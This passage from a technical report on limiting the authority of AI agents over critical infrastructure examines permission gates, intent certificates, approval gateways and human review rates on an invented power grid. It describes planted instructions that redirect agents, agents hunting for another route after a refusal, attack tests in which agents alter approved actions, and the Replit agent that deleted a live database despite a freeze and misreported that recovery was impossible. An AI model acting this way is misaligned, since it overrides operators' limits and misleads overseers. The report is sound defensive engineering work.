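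If the agent proposes and a person decides, the person can use information the gate doesn't have, such as that a crew has gone back to L7 to fetch a tool. This arrangement suits rare, serious commands. It depends on the person's attention, which declines as requests accumulate.

The agent can also trigger a procedure that engineers wrote, tested and approved in advance. It chooses which procedure to run and when, but the steps and their order are fixed. If the procedure closes L8 before opening L7, the agent cannot reverse them. Reviewers can examine a few dozen procedures one at a time, but they could never examine every command an agent might compose. The agent can still pick the wrong procedure, or run the right one at a bad time.

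An agent that can issue commands within limits can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a procedure, and it is also the practical choice for frequent small adjustments. The operator relies completely on the limits, and so should check whether the worst command they permit would be tolerable at the worst moment they permit it.

One agent can hold different levels for different commands. A cautious allocation for the invented network might look like this:

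| Task | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor loads and alarms | Read only | The task needs no command |
| Take L7 out of service for repairs | Propose to a person | The gate cannot measure where the crew is |
| Move the hospital from L7 to L8 | Trigger a pre-approved procedure | The order of steps is critical and always the same |
| Adjust generator G1 by up to 2 MW | Command within limits | The amount is easy to check, provided the gate also has current line loads |
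| Disconnect a dangerously overloaded line | None; relays do it | A missing or late command causes the harm |

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), from Microsoft's cloud networking group, ranks an agent's authority mainly by when a person gets involved. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. At the next, a person approves each action beforehand, and at the one after that, a person reviews each action afterwards. Above that, the agent handles approved categories of incident without a person. At the top level, it refines its own procedures. Reviewing actions afterwards works for a router that can return to its saved settings, but it is too late to prevent harm to a patient on a ventilator.

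Malik promotes an agent after a sustained record on measures such as its success rate, its unnecessary actions and how often people override it. If failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, the system automatically demotes the agent for that category. An operator of physical equipment could copy the demotion rule as it is. The promotion rule needs more care, because a falling override rate may mean either that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking.

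### Microsoft's eight-month deployment

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, report in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* on eight months of live use of layered permissions for AI agents in cloud network operations across hundreds of data centres. The system governed more than 20 specialised agents, over 60 playbooks (fixed workflows that engineers had reviewed and tested), more than 30 tools and 123 human users.

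Every request has to pass five layers, and any of them can refuse it:

1. **Platform:** the requester belongs to the required security group.
2. **Tool:** the agent may use, say, the service that maps the network but not the one that reaches devices.
3. **Function:** it may fetch details of a device but not update the configuration.
4. **Parameter:** it may not enter certain values, such as the name of a production environment.
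5. **Context:** it may act only during an active incident, for example, and on no more than ten devices.

A request also carries the identity of the person who delegated the task, the agent's identity and details of the incident. The agent gets only the permissions that all three allow, so it can never do more than that person could. Tying the request to an incident is close to declaring a purpose, but the design has no signed statement of intent like the one in Williams's draft.

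The system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts that it detected, and Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% of checks finished within 8.1 milliseconds. Most refusals came from the parameter layer, which suggests that limits should cover values as well as types of action. Agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated capabilities they did not have. Malik and colleagues therefore consider it essential to refuse anything the rules do not expressly allow.

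However, the rules barred the agents from changing production network devices or connecting to them directly. The agents also could not change the core platform, though they could write to some telemetry and corporate systems. When an agent identified a fix, it passed the job to a playbook, which made the change. Playbooks ran 1,474 times in the measurement period. In the terms used above, the agents had read-only access to devices and could trigger pre-approved procedures.

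The absence of unauthorised device writes therefore shows that a ban held. It is weak evidence about agents that are permitted to write to devices, because their permissions would allow the dangerous command. The figure also excludes any authorised playbook that ran at the wrong time. Malik gives some idea of how often an agent's judgement is wrong, reporting unnecessary fixes in under 5% of cases and no customer-visible harm. But Malik's paper describes an "execution agent" that applies fixes itself, which is hard to reconcile with the read-only agents in the access-control paper.

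Before relying on the 0.3%, a grid operator also needs to work out what it would mean on a power network. Malik and colleagues count 450 agent operations a day, so if the rate applies to those, the system blocked one or two legitimate operations daily. An engineer on a cloud network can usually retry a blocked operation, but on a power network that operation might be the opening of an overheating line. The design also requires the delegating person to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for incidents after hours.

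### What the safety case has to claim

A safety case for the invented agent needs a claim that evidence could refute, such as "on this network, with these limits, the gate will release fewer than one hazardous proposal in 1,000 years". "The agent is safe" is too vague to test. The operator then has to support the main claim with narrower ones:

- The analysis has found the commands and contexts that could cause serious harm.
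- The limits exclude them.
- No command reaches the equipment without passing the gate, and the gate applies the limits correctly.
- Refusals, delays and missing commands do not cause unacceptable harm themselves.
- The assumptions about the agent still hold, including how often it makes hazardous proposals.

The fourth claim depends on whether the equipment has a safe state to fall back on. The fifth needs continuing measurement, because a new model or set of tools can suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

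An operator of hazardous plant must show that a safety system achieves the required performance in its design, installation, operation and maintenance, according to *Control systems*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. That system includes everything the safety function needs, including the power supply. Protective systems should be independent of the control system and of each other. If the gate and the relay on L7 take their readings from the same sensor, one faulty sensor can defeat both.

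HSE also expects the operator to count failures of ordinary control equipment if they cause the protection to operate more often. Suppose the relays on the invented network had to operate twice a year before the agent was installed and ten times a year afterwards. Even if the relays were just as reliable, the operator should expect five times as many failures to operate.

### The failure budget

Suppose the invented agent makes 20 proposals a day and 1% of them are hazardous. That gives

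20 × 365 × 0.01 = 73 hazardous proposals a year,

or one every five days. If the operator tolerates one unsafe release in 1,000 years, the gate may miss at most

1 ÷ (73 × 1,000) ≈ 0.000014

of them, which is about 1.4 in 100,000. Showing so low a rate by testing alone would take an enormous number of trials.

The share of hazardous proposals that the gate may miss depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of proposals are hazardous. It would be ten times as large if only 0.1% were hazardous, and a tenth as large if planted notes pushed the figure to 10%. An attacker would also look for the particular proposals that the gate misses, so an average miss rate would be a very poor measure of the danger.

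The target of 1,000 years is also a choice. IEC defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A real operator would set a separate target for each hazard and justify it to the regulator, since a power cut to a street is easier to tolerate than one to a hospital.

Human approval cannot meet this budget by itself. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in 10 demands, or at best once in 100 if alarms, instructions and training receive exceptional care. These figures apply to people whose action is part of a safety function, and spotting the flaw in a plausible proposal may well be harder. At these rates, the 73 hazardous proposals would lead to about seven unsafe releases a year, or one every 16 months in the best case.

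A person and a gate together do better. If the person catches nine in ten of the proposals that the gate misses, the gate's allowed miss rate rises to about 1.4 in 10,000. This assumes that their errors are independent, but an engineer who wrote the wrong limit is likely to approve a command that the limit lets through, and one who trusts the gate may check less carefully.

### Reading the IEC 61508 scales

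IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. A level applies to a safety function, such as "refuse to open L7 while it is the hospital's only supply", so a vendor's claim of a "SIL 3 agent" would not mean much. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives the standard's two scales. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

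| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

IEC gives a risk reduction of 10,000 to 100,000 times for SIL 4, which matches the per-demand column. The HSE page lists the low-demand limit for SIL 4 as 10⁻⁶, which matches neither source, so an operator should not use that figure.

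The per-demand scale is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and no more than twice as often as engineers test them. The gate on the invented network receives 73 hazardous proposals a year, so the hourly scale applies. One unsafe release in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls in SIL 2. Looking up the equivalent probability per demand, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, on the per-demand scale would wrongly give SIL 4. The safety case should state the target rate and not just the level, because a gate at the weak end of SIL 2 would fail about once in 110 years.

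The current edition of the standard, the second, dates from 2010 and does not settle how to treat AI software. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides AI software into three classes. The new edition would cover class I without additions, and class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft applies integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software.

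An operator can largely avoid this question by writing the gate as conventional software and claiming a level only for it. The crisis classifier in Williams's recursive mode would raise the question again if it used machine learning.

### Why a wrong limit is a different kind of fault

The hourly scale suits a part that breaks. If the gate's processor fails and starts passing everything, the next hazardous proposal gets through, on average within five days. Engineers can estimate from past records how often such processors fail, and adding a second one helps because the two are unlikely to fail together.

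Suppose the engineer types the wrong switch number, and the token permits the agent to open the hospital's switch. Even with every component working correctly, the gate will release that command every time the agent proposes it, and so will a second gate with the same limits. Rausand calls this a *systematic failure*, one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, procedures or documents can remove. If such commands make up 1% of the hazardous proposals, and every token repeats the mistake, the gate releases 0.73 of them a year, which is 730 times the budget.

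IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures by requiring particular methods for specifying, building and checking a system, depending on the safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 2 certificate for the gate would be evidence that its makers followed those methods, but not that the engineer typed the right switch number.

Wrong specifications are a common cause of accidents in conventional plants. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents in which control systems failed. IEC reports that 44% had their primary cause in the specification and another 21% in design, installation or commissioning. The sample is small, comes from chemical plants and machinery, and dates from 1995, though HSE maintains that the findings still hold. The engineers in those plants wrote a specification once and had months to review it, whereas the shift engineer on the invented network writes part of a new one each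 time she signs a token.

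## Writing and approving limits that match what the operator means

On the invented network, the shift engineer's part of the specification begins as an instruction to the agent to "relieve the overload on line 7" (L7), which feeds the hospital. A person or program must turn that instruction into commands, targets, amounts and times before the gate can check anything. Her signature proves that she approved the result, but cryptography cannot show that the result matches what she meant.

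### Four things called intent

The designs described earlier use "intent" for anything from a class of action to a fingerprint of the agent's instructions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, separate the stages between a person's request and a record that a program can enforce:

| Term | Meaning | On the invented network |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed intent | The request as the person stated it | "Relieve the overload on line 7" |
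| Inferred intent | A program's interpretation of the request | Raise generators G1 and G2 until L7 is within its rating |
| Authorised intent | The part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow | Raise G1 only, because the agent's account does not cover G2 |
| Operational certificate | The bounded record that the server enforces | G1, increases only, up to a stated amount, until a stated time |

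None of these is the engineer's actual wish. Zhu and Wang define intent by the content of the request, not the user's state of mind. If the engineer knows that a crew is working near L8, the backup line, but doesn't mention it, no later stage can recover that fact.

The certificate works much like an intent token. It expires, lists permitted and prohibited classes of action, and limits resources and effects. It also carries a hash of the request, a confidence score and the furthest stage an action may reach, such as a draft for review. However, a server issues it after interpreting the user's message, without her signature, whereas Williams's principal signs the limits herself. The server takes authority only from the authenticated message. Attachments, tool results and the model's earlier replies may inform the agent's plan but cannot add permissions, so an instruction planted in a maintenance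 note should not widen the certificate.

### Why narrowing permission is not enough

Zhu and Wang's central rule is that a certificate, like the restrictions in DeepMind's token, may only narrow existing permission. Let *S* be the set of commands that the agent's account permits and *C* the set that the certificate permits. The gateway accepts only commands in *S* ∩ *C*, so it never accepts a command outside *S*, even if the program that interprets requests makes a mistake or an attacker controls it.

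Let *R* be the set of commands that the engineer's request justifies. She needs *S* ∩ *C* to lie inside *R*, but the rule does not ensure that. Suppose *S* covers generator G1 and every switch on the network, *R* contains only increases in G1's output, and *C* covers "switching and generation changes that affect L7". The certificate is far narrower than the account, yet it permits the agent to open L7 and cut off the hospital.

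Zhu and Wang show that executed actions stay within the request only under three further conditions. Every action must pass through the gateway. The certificate must be at least as strict as an independently written statement of what the request allows. The real effect of an action must stay within the estimate the gateway checked, which would not be true if a command to open one switch also tripped another. Their proof assumes the certificate is strict enough, so an operator has to establish that by testing.

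### What happened when language models wrote the certificates

In June 2026, Zhu and Wang tested certificates on OpenPort, an existing gateway that can turn an agent's proposed changes into drafts for review. The tasks were synthetic and concerned business records, not physical equipment.

The first test ran 176 tasks without a language model, using certificates that the researchers mostly wrote themselves or generated with simple rules. The gateway exposed an unnecessary high-risk tool or accepted a mismatched action in all 74 tasks that were attacks or ambiguous requests when it had no certificates, and in none of them when it did. Neither version carried out an unsafe action. The test shows that the gateway enforces a good certificate correctly.

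In the second test, three language models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 end-to-end trials. Of these, 198 involved attacks or ambiguous requests and 108 involved ordinary requests. Zhu and Wang counted cases of *unsafe accepted authority*, in which the gateway accepted an action that the request did not justify, even if the action went no further than a draft.

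| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe actions completed | 0 of 198 |
| Unsafe drafts accepted | 40 of 198 (0.0909 to 0.2727, depending on the model) |
| Ordinary tasks completed without review | 0 of 108 |
| Ordinary tasks that produced a draft for review | 36 of 108 |

In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent had inflated an amount, and the certificate's bound on it was missing or too weak. On the invented network, an equivalent certificate would record "raise G1" but omit the "2 MW", so a command for 20 MW would get through. In the other 16 drafts, a request to delete something passed as a request to create something.

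A draft has no effect on equipment, so it is not an unsafe release, but it becomes one if a tired reviewer approves it. Zhu and Wang found that they could eliminate all 40 by standardising the names and amounts in certificates and rejecting any that lacked exact bounds, but this also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They calculated both figures by rescoring recorded trials under rules they had written after studying the failures, so a fresh test might give worse results.

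The absence of completed unsafe actions is weak evidence that the certificates work, because OpenPort also completed none without certificates in the first test, and Zhu and Wang ran no comparison without them in the second. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot isolate the certificates' effect. Of the 108 ordinary tasks, 67 failed because the model produced a malformed command.

A separate test checked the certificates' accuracy on 55 requests per model. The models identified the right class of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. The model that was best at identifying resources also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. All three were older open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), and current models may do much better. Simple rule-based programs got the resources right in 90% to 99% of the 176 tasks, but the researchers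 built those tasks from templates, which favours fixed rules. Control rooms also handle many requests of a few standard types, so a form with a field for each line, generator and amount may work better there than free text.

In *From Scopes To Intent*, a presentation from the identity company Okta, Hingnikar and Aguiar say that inferring intent is still an unsolved problem. For agents whose actions nobody can know in advance, they repeat Karl McGuinness's advice to "lead with containment". For a grid operator, that means limiting the permissions on the agent's account, so that even a badly written certificate allows little.

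### A full set of limits for the example

At 14:00 on the invented network, L7 is carrying 11.5 MW against a rating of 10 MW. L8 is healthy but disconnected. G1 is at the hospital's end of L7, so each extra megawatt from G1 takes about one megawatt off the line. The engineer wants L7 at 9.5 MW or less, with no interruption to anyone's supply. Her limits could be:

| Part | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
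| Purpose | "Relieve the overload on line 7" | For the log; the gate cannot test it |
| Parties | Shift engineer, network agent, control-room gate | Nobody else can use the token |
| Period | 14:00 to 14:30 | She will review the situation at 14:30 |
| Permitted command | Raise G1's output | It is the only change she wants without being asked |
| Amount | 2 MW a command, 3 MW in all | L7 must shed 2 MW, and demand may rise |
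| Pace | At least three minutes between commands | G1 and the readings need time to settle |
| Conditions | L7 above 9.5 MW, on a reading less than ten seconds old | The agent should stop when the job is done |
| Separate approval | The fixed procedure that moves the hospital to L8 | A mistake could cut off the hospital |
| Cancellation | Any line enters or leaves service | The engineer's assumptions no longer hold |
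| Delegation | None | The task does not need a helper |
| Everything else | Refused | This includes lowering G1 and operating single switches |

Some of these limits close gaps in the earlier examples. Because the token permits only increases, a planted note can no longer cause the agent to lower G1. The cancellation rule covers the storm that disconnects a neighbouring line three minutes after she signs. Enforcing the 3 MW total again requires a gate that keeps a running count.

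The limits have to name L7 and G1 by their identifiers in the equipment register, because "line 7" could also mean the seventh entry on an alarm screen. The limits do not establish that permitted commands are harmless in combination, or that the rest of the network can take the extra output, which needs a physical calculation.

### One reading too broad and one too narrow

Suppose the token instead permits "any switching or generation change on equipment connected to L7 that reduces its load". This follows the engineer's words closely, but it also permits opening L7, which reduces its load to zero. The gate therefore releases that command and the hospital loses its supply. This can happen without an attacker, because disconnecting the line is a literal way to relieve it.

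Broad limits also let the agent try something else after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that stay within their permissions but exceed the task, and that look for another route when someone denies a request. If the gate refuses a change to G1 because a reading is out of date, an agent with the broad token could try to operate a switch instead.

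Now suppose the token permits only "raise G1 by 2 MW, once, before 14:05". The agent does this at 14:02 and L7 falls to 9.5 MW. At 14:10, demand at the hospital rises by 1 MW, which overloads L7 again at 10.5 MW. The gate refuses any further increase to G1, which is a false refusal. If nobody acts, the relay eventually disconnects L7 and the hospital loses its supply, just as it did under the broad reading. The limits in the table would have allowed the extra megawatt.

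The engineer could catch both errors by running a few sample commands against the limits before signing. The gate should allow an increase of 2 MW in G1, refuse to open L7, refuse a second increase of 2 MW and ask her before moving the hospital to L8. Checking those four results would be easier than proofreading the limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly proposes, as an idea for future studies to test, that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start a task instead of only asking about individual actions along the way.

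### Approving the command that will run

The engineer has to approve the hospital's transfer to L8 separately. Her approval protects the hospital only if the gate executes the same command she approved and she can see what that command is. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) treats these as separate properties. *Effect binding* means that an approval is valid only for one exact action with all its details. *Trusted display* means that software outside the agent's control writes the description the approver reads.

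They built a gateway, ASU, with both properties. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine.
2. The gateway puts the action into a standard form and computes a hash of it.
3. The user's phone shows an approval card that the gateway has written from the standard form. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
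4. If the user approves, the phone signs the hash together with a number that is valid only once.
5. The gateway executes its own stored copy of the action. If the agent sends a different version, the hash does not match and the gateway refuses it.

In simulated attacks, Kodathala and colleagues tried to swap the action after approval, reuse an old approval or extend an approval to a new recipient. These attacks always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session, and never succeeded against ASU. Effect binding is not standard in existing software. Of the eight agent-framework approval mechanisms they could test, four allowed the action to be changed after a person had approved it. An operator who buys an agent framework should test for this before relying on its approval step.

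A trusted display matters when the agent lies or has been misled. In one test, the user asked for a report to go to a manager, and the agent added an attacker as a hidden recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the request when shown the agent's own description and refused it when shown the gateway's card. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card.

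The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none before. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without it the rate would have been about 2%. An approver who sees more detail has more to object to, so an operator should also measure false refusals.

The benefit depends on the approver reading the right part of the card. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that described the user's real task while requesting something else. When the approver compared the displayed action with the task, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% with the card. When the approver believed the agent's explanation, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with either the description or the card, but only 5% once the researchers removed the explanation from the card. The language models were not misled this way, but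 people might be, so leaving the agent's explanation off the approval screen is safer in a control room.

The experiments found no measurable difference between using a separate phone and a trusted display on the agent's own machine, but none involved an attacker who controlled that display, so the result does not apply to a compromised workstation. ASU also did not solve flooding. Even with limits on the number of requests, an agent that sent many still got a harmful one past a simulated person 45% to 60% of the time. All the approvers were simulations or language models, so the results do not show how often an engineer would notice a bad command.

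An accurate description of a command may still leave its effect unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the approval request did not make the command's effect clear. "Open switch SW-71" has the same fault. The engineer needs to read "This disconnects L7. L8 is not connected. The hospital will lose its supply." To generate this message, the gate needs measurements that the agent cannot alter.

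When a token covers a range of commands, effect binding has no single effect to bind, so the signature binds the limits on those commands instead. The display should show the most extreme result the limits permit, such as "G1 may rise by up to 3 MW before 14:30".

### How often people catch a bad proposal

Anthropic ran an experiment on human approval while it was replacing that approval in its own product. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and that partway through each session the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

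The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a control-room engineer would probably do better. But their miss rate of 86.4% is far worse than HSE's usual assumption of one failure in 10. On the invented network, HSE's assumption gave about seven unsafe releases a year, while the testers' rate would give 63.

The figures also give reason to doubt that a person and an automated check make errors independently. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed, or 5%. The earlier estimate that the engineer in the invented network catches nine in ten of the gate's misses therefore looks very optimistic. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

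*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Expertise reduces it but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. An engineer would have the same reason to trust an agent that had performed well for months.

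*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathologists, who abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate is lower partly because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. The pathologists also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. Time pressure made these errors more severe but not more frequent.

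The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. The engineer on the invented network should therefore be able to change 2 MW to 1 MW on the approval screen as easily as she can press "approve". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an existing product, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, that lets a person modify an action's parameters before it runs.

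Asking for approval less often may also help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then tires. The reviewer's reliability at request number *n* is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to 60% by the 45th request. In a simulation with 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything, and 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, as the model assumes, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so fewer requests would not have fixed the problem.

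### Testing the approval step

An operator who counts human approval as a safety control should measure how often approvers miss problems, using the same people, screens and workload as in real operation. The approvers' own opinions of their performance are a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and many missed defects that produced no visible error but were still highly confident. They often ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

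*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a suitable set-up for power grids. In its trials, a participant sits at two consoles. One shows a simulated live network, and the other shows an AI tool's recommendations and a "study mode" for trying out responses. The participant finds the problem, chooses a remedy and applies it to the simulated network. An operator could add harmful proposals to trials like these and count how many the engineers approve. Some of the trials should come late in a shift and after a long run of good proposals.

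To show with 95% confidence that engineers miss fewer than one in 10 harmful proposals, the operator needs 29 independent trials without a miss. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, it needs 299. These figures come from (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials if the true miss rate is *p*. Even one miss in 100 is too many for the invented network's failure budget, so approval can support the gate but not replace it. The trials also need to use harmful proposals like those the gate is likely to miss, because Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the automated check missed.

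The same trials could compare ways of presenting a decision. In one version, the engineer could propose her own remedy before seeing the agent's, as in the pathology study. In another, she could choose from several options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that lets grid operators choose among alternative plans for relieving overloaded lines. Offering a choice may encourage operators to compare plans, but it does not help if every plan rests on the same misinterpretation.

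### Who should write the limits

Limits can come from engineers at design time, from the agent or from the engineer on shift. Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, describe software called Omnigent that supports more than one of these arrangements. If an agent works alone, its owner fixes the limits in advance and the agent cannot change them. If it works with a person, the person describes the task, the agent drafts the limits, and the person approves them. The agent cannot edit or remove a limit. If it adds one, a person must approve the addition, which cannot override an existing refusal.

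These restrictions exist because a planted instruction could lead an agent to declare a broad purpose for itself. In the paper's demonstration, an agent checks the quality of a database in which an attacker has hidden a request to grant an outsider access. The limits allow the agent to read the data, require approval before it posts a summary, and forbid it from granting access, so the attack fails. The demonstration is a single example from a vendor, and its limits only classify tools as allowed, needing approval or denied. In the invented network, a limit of this kind would permit "raise G1" without specifying a number.

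Limits that people write for themselves can also work less well than hoped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three arrangements among 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person |
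|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 54% | 10.0 |
| The person sets rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions later, and they approved most of the unrequested actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

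Yan's participants had only four broad categories, such as "spend money", and about 11 minutes for the whole study. A trained engineer with precise fields to fill in should write better rules, but she could fall into the same habit on the invented network by marking every switching operation "ask" and then approving each request as it arrives.

| Who writes the limits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
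|---|---|---|
| Engineers, at design time | Time for independent review and testing | The limits may not fit today's conditions, which tempts designers to make them broad |
| The agent, with human approval | Quick, and specific to the task | The draft may omit exact bounds, and safety then depends on the reviewer |
| The shift engineer | She knows the current situation | She may be in a hurry, mistype a number or defer every decision |

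A combination suits critical infrastructure best. On the invented network, engineers would write and test a template for relieving an overloaded line months in advance. It would fix the permitted command types, the conditions and the maximum amounts. The shift engineer would choose the line, the generator and the amount, and the agent could suggest values that she is free to change. The gate would reject any token outside the template, so neither a misled agent nor a tired engineer could add the hospital's switch. If no template fits the problem, the agent should only advise, and the engineer should operate the equipment herself.

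## Making the check unavoidable and proving it correct

A well-written template protects the hospital on the invented network only if every command must pass through the gate and the gate applies the limits correctly. Every proof about a gate assumes that no command can bypass it, so an operator should establish that before paying for a proof.

### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent ran the command despite a "code and action freeze" and instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr, eleven of the warnings to the agent were in capital letters.

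The freeze was only text that a language model usually follows, and nothing in the software enforced it. The agent also had direct access to the live database during development work, so nothing blocked the command once the agent produced it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture that uses this case, lists the missing controls: a policy check in code, separate credentials for development and live data, human approval of the exact change, and a record of the effect that did not come from the agent. The agent had reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then restored it.

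Replit's chief executive announced separate development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases stops the agent from changing the live one directly. However, according to Replit's current documentation, when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, also apply to the live one. A control room could have the same weakness if an agent cannot access live controllers but can edit a settings file that an engineer later loads onto them.

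### What complete mediation needs in a control room

The agent must hold no credentials that the equipment accepts. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, recommend isolating the agent and giving the credentials only to a trusted broker. On the invented network, the agent would send a proposal to the gate, which would use its own credentials to command the switch. Permission prompts in an agent product are a poor substitute for withholding credentials. UT Austin points out that they cover the agent's tool calls, so a program that contacts an outside service directly never triggers them. Microsoft's cloud-network deployment was stricter than the broker design, since its agents could not change production devices at all.

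The agent must also have only one path to the equipment, through the gate. Most plants have several paths, such as engineering workstations, a vendor's remote-maintenance link and the panel on the equipment itself. People need some of these in an emergency, so the operator can't remove them all, but the agent must not be able to use any of them. The gate must also receive a record of what people do through them, or it will use outdated information about the network. An operator can look for bypasses on test equipment by switching the gate off and trying every account, tool and network connection the agent has, to see whether any of them can still operate the equipment.

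The engineer's signing key should be kept in a device that the agent's computer cannot reach, and only the gate should hold its equipment credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small broker that binds each token to one machine, much as NIST recommends. An attacker who can pass as that machine can still use a stolen token, so the key that identifies each machine needs as much protection as the tokens.

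The gate needs a reliable clock because expiry times depend on it. If the gate on the invented network runs ten minutes slow, a token that should expire at 14:30 works until 14:40. If it runs fast, the gate refuses valid commands. Substations often take their time from satellite signals, which attackers can jam or imitate, so the gate should compare at least two sources and raise an alarm when they differ. Sensors need accurate clocks too, because the token in the earlier example requires a reading less than ten seconds old. If the sensor's clock is ten seconds ahead, a reading 19 seconds old passes.

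Finally, the engineer must be able to cancel a token quickly, but Williams's draft has no method for this. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks for cancellation on every call and also refuses any token derived from a cancelled one. This is simple with one gate, but with gates in several substations, the cancellation has to reach each of them. The operator must also decide what a gate does when it loses contact. If it refuses every command, it may block a necessary one, but if it keeps accepting tokens, a stolen 30-minute token could work for up to half an hour. Cancelling a token also cannot recall a command that the gate has already released.

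### What older industrial protocols make difficult

Many controllers use protocols that predate concern about hostile networks, such as the common Modbus protocol, which dates from 1979. A basic Modbus command to change a setting contains little more than a device number, a function code, an address and a value. It has no field for a signature or the sender's identity, and the controller carries out commands from any machine that can reach it. Newer secured versions exist, and DNP3, a protocol common in electricity networks, has an optional authentication extension, but much installed equipment does not support these additions.

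Such a controller cannot check an intent token or distinguish the gate's commands from the agent's. The operator therefore has to use wiring and firewalls to ensure that only the gate and the engineers' own equipment can reach the controller. One forgotten modem would let commands bypass the gate, and the controller would not flag them.

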